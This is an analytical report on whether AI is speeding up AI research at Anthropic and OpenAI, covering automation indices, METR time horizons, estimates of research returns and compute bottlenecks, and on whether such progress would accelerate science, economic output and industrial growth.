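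The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it sorted into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weights each category by the staff time spent on it and has published only the overall shares, without the task list or individual ratings.

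Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Claude rates its own work too generously. Weighting by staff time could instead bias the index downward, since a task that AI has almost taken over uses little staff time and so counts for little. The rise from 1% to 26% exaggerates the speed of change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to AL4 by August.

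OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Using figures from the same report, the technology writer Ramez Naam noted that OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the figure for July was no better than the average.

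The same system can be described as an "intern" that handles days of work and as a model that becomes unreliable after 15 minutes, because the first description allows for people stepping in. The lack of improvement up to July is more surprising, but it may be partly due to researchers giving models harder work as they trust them more. OpenAI would have to give successive models the same tasks to rule this out.

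An AI could succeed at assigned tasks but lack research judgement, such as knowing which questions are worth studying. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still did the work that determined whether the research was any good.

Chan and colleagues cite some evidence that AI is also acquiring research judgement. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and in some situations they predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. An automated system also generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the conference itself. The first two results come from settings where success is easy to score or the options are already given, so they are weaker evidence that AI can decide what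 would count as a good answer.

### Why time horizons no longer measure the best models well

METR's time horizon has been the most widely used measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR hired programmers and timed them on each task in its test suite, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. METR can use these times to compare very different models on one scale. The tasks that models could complete went from ones that take people about two seconds, for GPT-2 in 2019, to ones that take about three hours, for GPT-5 in 2025.

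According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024.

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks difficult enough for its tests. It could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's comment that this was "at the upper end of what [METR] can measure without new tasks". To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to see it fail enough tasks. When only a few tasks are that long, one or two lucky successes can shift the estimate by many hours.

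The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is shorter. In April, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's capability scores to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite, and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. Todd called the 80% prediction a key thing to watch. Naam reports that METR later estimated the 80% horizon at 3 hours. So on the part of the scale that METR could still measure, the jump was smaller than the capability scores implied.

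Even an accurate horizon only measures performance on test tasks. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks. That is 16 times the length OpenAI found for its own research work. He acknowledges that the tasks are different. A test task has clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier decisions and have no agreed measure of success.

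### Whether progress has become faster

If AI were greatly accelerating research, new models should be improving faster than before. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

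AI is very unlikely to have caused that acceleration by doing the research, since as late as January 2025 it wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. People can therefore almost double the pace of AI progress by finding a better method, which makes any later doubling harder to attribute to AI.

Since then, the index has risen at a steady but very fast rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam quotes, five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so at 15 points a year, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows eightfold every year.

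AI assistance may have kept the trend steady by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which could otherwise have slowed progress. But between 2025 and the autumn of 2026, AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, and the public record of the best models shows no corresponding acceleration in that period.

Anthropic's internal version of the index does show an acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the scores that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic split the trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth was 15.5 points a year before the split and 28.8 after, or 1.86 times as fast. When it split the trend one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth was 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after, or 4.28 times as fast. The second estimate relies heavily on a single two-month jump,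 and Todd warned at the time that Mythos Preview might be a fluke.

METR's report of 5 November 2026 used much more information. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied METR with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, records of training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had become about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

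This was a larger speedup than Anthropic had reported. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, and thezvi reports that its estimate was at least 1.5 times. METR's finding also makes it less likely that the speedup is a fluke, because a fast trend that continues for a year does not depend on one model.

Part of the disagreement with Epoch's steady trend comes from unreleased models, which Epoch cannot test. But thezvi says recent internal models only raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so they cannot explain most of the disagreement. Epoch's index also follows the best model from any company, whereas METR's looked only at Anthropic. Anthropic could speed up by catching up with its rivals and then overtaking them, while the overall frontier moved at much the same rate.

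METR thought that AI caused most of the acceleration because training compute, which could have been another cause, had not started growing any faster, and because staff reported large gains from AI, consistent with a doubling of the pace. The attribution therefore relies on ruling out one other explanation and on the kind of self-reports that METR had criticised in May. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work.

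The news article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes further reservations in the report. The acceleration might not extend from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade to messier work. Anthropic might also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger than they are. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these problems are, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

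### How strong the loop is now

A faster pace does not mean that the loop could run by itself. AI companies have more than doubled their research staff each year since late 2022, and their computing power has also grown. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the usual growth still contributed to progress.

The strength of a loop is the amount of further progress that each gain produces. If a 10% improvement in AI enables enough extra research to produce another 10% improvement, the loop has a strength of 1 and can sustain itself. At a strength of 0.5, the first 10% leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. A loop of strength s, where s is below 1, multiplies progress from other sources by 1/(1 − s).

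In September 2026, Naam argued that the present loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, which would mean AI is making overall progress 11% to 25% faster. He still expects very rapid improvement, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues are less doubtful and think it likely that productivity gains from newer systems are approaching the threshold for an explosion, though they cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, for the view that gains from automation have not yet reached it.

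METR's later figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.45. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.3, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 0.24. If AI caused the entire increase, the strength would be about 0.47. At these strengths, the loop would need to become two to four times stronger to sustain itself. If the total speedup were only 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, the strength would be close to 0.1, in line with Naam's estimate. If the speedup were 3 and AI caused all of it, the strength would be about 0.67.

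This calculation assumes the faster pace has stabilized. If Anthropic got a one-off boost from adopting better tools, the pace could fall again as ideas get harder to find, and the true strength would be lower. If its newest models have not yet had their full effect, the true strength would be higher. A year of data is not enough to tell which is the case.

The number of AI agents at work also raises doubts about how much each contributes. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each had matched a human researcher, the company's research effort would have grown many times over, yet its progress only doubled. Either an agent contributes much less than a researcher, or a lot of extra thinking yields only a little extra progress, because of duplicated work or a shortage of experiments.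 Better models will fix the first problem but may make little difference to the second.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. In the standard model, its strength equals r, the returns to research effort, once AI does all the research. A weak loop today therefore does not rule out an explosion later. Several researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of AI and related fields. The general approach, as Eth and Davidson describe it, is to compare the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers needed to sustain it.

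The calculation of a tenfold pace in a year and a half uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. They measured progress by how much less computation researchers needed to train a system to a given level of performance, and research effort by the number of different authors who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide, and in two of the three areas they extended well below 1.

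Tadepalli collects these results with others, including *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and *Estimating idea production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024):

| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
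| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's own estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that a fully automated loop would accelerate. But the studies share many of the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent.

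One weakness is that counting authors can mismeasure research effort. Suppose efficiency in some field doubled three times while the number of authors doubled twice, giving an r of 1.5. If ideas from neighbouring fields also helped, and total research effort doubled four times, the true r was only 0.75. Chan and colleagues note that the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether the number of people left out of the count grew faster or slower than the number included.

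Another difficulty is that most estimates of r use the cost of training a model of given ability, whereas the cost of running one is most relevant to how many AI researchers a company can run. The estimates also tend to leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for models to use tools. Including these improvements could make r higher.

The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations to see how much each contributed. According to Tadepalli's summary, the innovations they studied made training about 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700 of this, and only a 2.6-fold improvement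 was independent of scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings much larger gains when a company has a lot of computing power than when it has little.

The effect on r can be large. Tadepalli assumes that research effort at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in logarithmic terms. If efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, an estimate based on the price of running models, r is about 1.4. If it improves only at the scale-independent rate of about 9% a year, r is about 0.1. The lower figure is too pessimistic for a company whose hardware stopped growing today, because the company could still benefit from new algorithms suited to the huge amount of computing power it already had. But nobody knows how much of the historical rate of efficiency improvement would continue.

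Tadepalli therefore concludes that better data on efficiency would do the most to settle the question. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

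### Whether experiments would hold research back

A shortage of experiments could end the speedup even if r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on what counts as an experiment.

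Suppose a company's computing power for experiments and its largest training run have both grown tenfold over a few years. What these figures imply about the number of experiments it can run depends on how large the experiments need to be. The company can run ten times as many if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training run. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

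Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, but they often fail to reveal a method whose advantage appears only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that such methods produced most of the past gains in efficiency, which favours the pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's evidence. An experienced researcher, or a very capable AI system, might still recognise from a small experiment that a method's advantage grows with scale.

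METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that limits on experiments, training compute, data or new algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also continues to add computers, so the finding gives little evidence about what would happen if the supply were fixed.

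Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies already have models generate their own attempts at problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research may suit this method, since a computer can test many changes quickly. The method gets far less feedback from research that takes months to show whether an idea was good.

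### Why the estimates differ, and what would settle the matter

Much of the disagreement arises because Naam estimates how strong the loop is with today's partial automation, while Ho and Whitfill's figures describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Both estimates could be right. If r is 1.5 and each doubling of AI efficiency adds only 10% of a doubling to research effort, the loop has a strength of 0.15, which is within Naam's range. Full automation would raise the strength to 1.5. The remaining dispute is over whether AI can take on the rest of the work, and whether r would stay as high once hardware stopped growing.

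They also make different assumptions about what better AI would do. Ho and Whitfill treat software quality as a single quantity. Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, but does not separately model AI that chooses research directions better than any human. Such a system might learn more from each experiment, which would weaken the compute bottleneck as well as raise r. Naam emphasises how often current models fail at short tasks, and doubts that even autonomous research would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

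AI companies hold much of the data that could narrow these differences. Chan and colleagues call for figures on how companies split their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. With a record of results, these figures would help show whether more thinking can replace experiments. The companies could also measure how quickly the cost of running their best models at a fixed level of performance is falling, the figure Tadepalli most needs. Repeated tests on the same real research tasks would show whether AI needs less human help or is just getting different work.

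However, the effects of staff, computing power and AI assistance are hard to separate in historical records because all three have grown together. A company could separate them by experiment. For example, it could give some teams much more AI labour for several months while holding their computing power constant, and compare them with teams that received more computing power instead. If the first group's results kept improving without slowing, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much weaker. A few months would still be too short to show how fast good ideas run out.

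METR has already seen some of the relevant data at Anthropic, including the history of algorithmic efficiency, staffing and computing use. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would report on its own rate of progress. If McCandlish is right about the roadmap, publishing everything would also be risky, and the most useful evidence may have to go to governments or independent auditors to examine in private.

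## Would faster AI progress speed up the rest of science and technology?

AI research is an unusually easy field for AI to speed up, because its experiments run on computers and most give an answer within days or months. A pharmacologist has to wait for patients to recover, and a physicist may have to wait for governments to build an accelerator. So even very rapid AI progress would not guarantee a technology explosion. For one to happen, abundant AI thinking would also have to speed up slow, physical work, or bring so much progress in other fields that the slow ones hardly mattered.

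### The calculation behind "a century in a decade"

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply Charles Jones's equation for the growth of ideas to technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both values come from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of falling research productivity. With research effort growing by 4% a year, these values give the baseline of 1.25% annual growth in technology (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

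To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to keep growing by about 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, because good ideas run out ten times as fast. Over the decade, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, which gives the 600-fold requirement.

The figure is slightly too low. Ten years of 4% growth compound to 48%, so keeping the pace at ten times the baseline requires 48% growth a year, not 40%, and a total rise of about 1,090-fold. With the smaller rise, the equation gives 91 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves use "roughly 1,000x" later in the paper.

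A general formula makes it possible to test other growth paths. The number of years of ordinary progress that fit into the decade is

N = (1/k) · ln(1 + k · I)

where k is λ · ln(1.04), and I is the total over ten years of (L/L₀)^λ, with L₀ the research effort at the start. In the conservative case, research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold in all. (One passage in the paper says "ten billion-fold", but its table has the right number.) I is then about 145,000 and N is 284 years. If AI first doubles the world's research effort by reaching parity with human researchers, N is 302, in line with the paper's figure of more than 300.

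Three centuries of progress is still a small return on ten million times the effort. For the economy as a whole, the returns to research effort, r, are about 0.3 (0.75 ÷ 2.4), while central estimates for AI software are around or above 1. On these numbers, technology in general would therefore not sustain its own acceleration. The speedup depends on the number of AI researchers continuing to grow, through better AI software and more chips.

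The low returns reflect a long historical pattern. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes the same pattern in very different fields.

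The calculation already allows for this decline, since β comes from the same data. But the data cover a 20-fold rise in effort over 90 years, while the conservative case applies the fitted equation to a rise 500,000 times larger over 10 years.

### How many researchers can work at once

λ is one of the least certain parts of that extrapolation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is hard to estimate. It has a large effect on the required rise, while β has none because the target is a number of years of ordinary progress. The table assumes that research effort grows at a steady rate for ten years with no initial jump.

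| λ | Effect on pace of 100 times the researchers | Rise needed for a century in a decade | Years of progress in the conservative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | about 850-fold | 316 |
| 0.75 | 32-fold | about 2,600-fold | 284 |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | about 25,000-fold | 222 |

When λ is 0.75, the requirement is higher here than on the path with a jump, because researchers who arrive late in the decade have little time to contribute. Even when λ is 0.5, the conservative case is nearly 400 times the requirement, so ordinary uncertainty about λ does not change the conclusion.

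AI might face a smaller penalty than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent penalty comes from a decline in average ability as more people enter research. Copies of an AI system would not have that problem, but they might have a different one, since a million copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

A more serious possibility is that the equation has the wrong form. It implies that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by the same percentage however many there already are. The economist Phil Trammell suggested an alternative in which every tenfold rise in effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If growth starts at 1.5% a year, each tenfold rise adds about 2.6 percentage points, so a ten-million-fold rise brings growth to 19.6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who discuss this alternative in a footnote,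 concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

It is weaker than they suggest. Growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, when effort has risen by the full ten million-fold. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, or seven times the baseline. That is about 70 years of progress in a version that assumes ideas never get harder to find.

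Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. Better tools raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at once. But inventing those tools also takes research, which has its own limit.

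In Trammell's model, the pace of progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for coordinating them. If coordination improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard equation still holds. If it lags behind, growth may accelerate more slowly or settle at a higher but constant rate. Trammell thinks a technological explosion would probably still happen, but that nobody can forecast its timing from past growth rates alone. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

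### When thinking has to wait for experiments

The calculation so far has treated thinking as the only input to research. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the 620-fold requirement rises to about 7,400-fold, which is close to the 10,000-fold allowance they settle on.

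This version sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, so a laboratory with one microscope could match one with a thousand if its scientists did enough thinking. If σ is below 1, a shortage of equipment caps research progress, as a shortage of experiments does in AI research.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones models research with σ below 1. He relies partly on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Its median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. This evidence is indirect because the study compared teams with different members, not laboratories with different machines.

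Suppose a field spends a share u of its budget on things AI cannot improve. His model implies that AI that is infinitely productive at everything else would multiply the field's pace by at most u^(−1/(1−σ)), which is 1/u² when σ is 0.5. At that value, a tenfold speedup is possible only if u is no higher than 32%.

Benjamin Jones notes that people account for about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings for the other third. If AI did all the people's work and left the rest unchanged, research could go up to nine times faster. If AI couldn't do some of the human work, such as handling samples, and the share left unchanged rose from one-third to one-half, the limit would be four times faster.

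These initial speedups would fade as ideas got harder to find. With no later growth in equipment, the equation from the previous calculation gives about 44 years of progress in the decade for a ninefold initial speedup and about 26 for a fourfold one. Both would be extraordinary by historical standards but fall short of a century of progress. Research budgets could also grow. In Benjamin Jones's model, the pace of progress rises in proportion to spending, so a field limited to a fourfold speedup could reach tenfold with 2.5 times the money. Research is only about 3% of the economy, so an increase of that size is affordable. Whether equipment could multiply much further depends on how fast industry can grow.

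Averages hide large differences between fields. In pure mathematics, u is close to zero, and Benjamin Jones accepts that superintelligent AI could speed up the field enormously.

AI could greatly shorten chip design, because engineers work in software and test most of a design by simulation. But they still wait months for a factory to turn a finished design into working chips, and a new manufacturing process takes years to develop.

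In drug development, AI could speed up the search for a promising molecule, but developers must still test it in cells, animals and people. A treatment meant to prevent relapse within five years needs about five years of observation, however intelligent its designers are. Companies can run many trials in parallel, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fixed delays would only postpone the start of the fast decade. That is right for a single round of trials, but if each round builds on the results of the last, only two five-year rounds fit into a decade, compared with twenty in a century.

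The need for experiments limits how much AI could speed up science, most of all in particle physics. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after CERN had built a 27-kilometre accelerator. A million brilliant theorists could have made more predictions in that time, but nobody would have known which were true without the accelerator.

### Better experiments and simulations

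MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to use experiments far more efficiently when thinking is abundant. If equipment were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing each experiment and analysing the results. AI systems could also search old data for things people had missed.

AI could speed up drug development even if each trial took as long as it does now. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI could predict which would succeed, the same number of trials could yield about ten times as many new medicines. But many drugs fail because of facts about the human body that nobody yet knows, and trials are one of the main ways to learn them. AI could probably achieve some of this improvement using existing data, but it is unlikely to achieve all of it.

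Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this could work in areas including materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. Their most impressive example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to do what AlphaFold did in one year.

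Benjamin Jones uses AlphaFold to argue the opposite. It made a central task in drug design vastly faster, but drug design as a whole did not speed up very much. Both arguments are right about their own part of the process. AlphaFold shows that thinking can replace a slow experiment when there are enough data to learn from, as with the many protein structures that scientists had measured over decades. It also shows that a field gains little when AI removes one bottleneck and leaves the rest.

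Unlike AlphaFold, AGI would take over nearly all the cognitive tasks at once, which weakens much of the historical evidence for bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. But choosing hypotheses is also cognitive work, so AGI would do it. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical ones and any work that people insisted on keeping for themselves.

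### From fast fields to a faster economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat progress as an average in which fast fields make up for slow ones, so a speedup in some fields could be enough. Benjamin Jones replies that there is a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If computing becomes nearly free while building and nursing stay expensive, people will spend most of their money on those, and further gains in computing will add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this in a footnote, where they note that a sector can become so productive that it shrinks as a share of the economy.

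*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much "weak links", the tasks that AI doesn't improve, would limit gains in output. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI made everything that software does infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive, which the paper uses to represent automating all cognitive work, would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3.

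The 18% is too low as a forecast because it is based on everyone staying in their present job. If the people whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by nearly 80%. That is still far less than the roughly 250% rise in productivity that a century of progress would bring at the 1.25% baseline rate.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines across the whole economy start to improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model cannot settle the main question, whether AI is a break with the past, because each case assumes an answer to it. The inputs are also shaky, because the draft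 is preliminary and its record of which tasks machines took over comes from asking ChatGPT, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving quickly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

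Adoption takes time as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing useful products, and spreading them through society. They argue that the last stage is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

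Some of these delays come from rules that governments could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. A government that feared falling behind a rival could quickly drop such a rule, but it would find it harder to make doctors trust a new treatment or to retrain a workforce.

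Weak links protect much less against dangerous technologies, because making a weapon requires advances only in the few fields it draws on. Charles Jones argues that weak links may even bring the risks of AI sooner while delaying the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to do great damage. For example, someone who used AI to hack a virology laboratory would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

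### What AI has done for science and output so far

The results from 2026 fit the division between thinking and physical work fairly well. Mathematics has gained the most. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

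The model needed no laboratory to produce its results, and the bottleneck became the time mathematicians had to check them. Lean removes much of that bottleneck, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims and judge which of the 722 results matter. Until mathematicians have done so, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress.

The evidence from biology is less clear. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery depended on years of laboratory work, and AI helped interpret experiments rather than replace them. The dispute makes it hard to say how much time Claude saved.

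Even in software, which has almost no physical bottlenecks, AI has increased activity much more than output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Under Amdahl's law, a gap of this size would arise if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release, since 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is about 1.3. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range. Better AI could take over more of the remaining work, such as testing and review. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests a limit outside production, because users have limited time to try new programs.

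Scientific publishing shows a similar gap. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million natural science papers. The study found that scientists who use AI tools publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, but that the range of topics across science as a whole shrank by nearly 5% and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Some of the individual advantage may come from differences between early adopters and other scientists. The narrower range of topics is a bad sign for a general technology explosion, which needs progress across many fields.

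*How AI could slow scientific progress*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that scientific progress has slowed even though the number of papers doubles every 12 years and research spending by the top seven funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021. They compare using AI to raise the output of papers with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would speed up science if it mainly helped scientists write more papers. It applies less to AI that could also check results, notice neglected questions and choose better experiments, because some of what holds science back is a shortage of good thinking.

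## How fast could factories, energy and machines grow?

If industry could build laboratories and instruments faster, shortages of them would hold science back less. Industrial growth also affects which irreversible changes are possible. Making an engineered pathogen might take only one laboratory, but building a vastly larger nuclear arsenal, or enough power stations to warm the planet with their waste heat, would take enormous industrial output.

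*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) calculates that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. The world made roughly 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Making eight billion would take about 500 years at that rate, or about nine years if production doubled every year.

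### Machines that make machines

In a common textbook model of the economy, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%, so owners have little reason to keep adding machines. Rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots and AI could do people's jobs, a company could buy workers the way it buys machines. Doubling both would double output, and the owners could use that output to build more of both. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a network of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network as a whole can reproduce itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

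The speed of this process depends on T, the number of years the network takes to produce goods worth as much as itself. If the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the network grows at a rate of 1/T a year and doubles in about 0.69 × T (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling takes less than T because the first new machines start producing before the last ones are finished. If the owners reinvest a share s, and a fraction d of the equipment wears out each year, the growth rate is s/T − d.

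Davidson and Hadshar estimate T from American manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a T of about 2.1 years. If all output is reinvested and no equipment wears out, the formula gives a doubling time of 17 months. If half of output is reinvested and 5% of equipment wears out each year, the doubling time is 3.6 years.

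Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years and adjust it. New factories take time to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of replacing human workers. But automated factories could run day and night, and they think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less. That estimate depends heavily on the management gain, which has the least evidence behind it.

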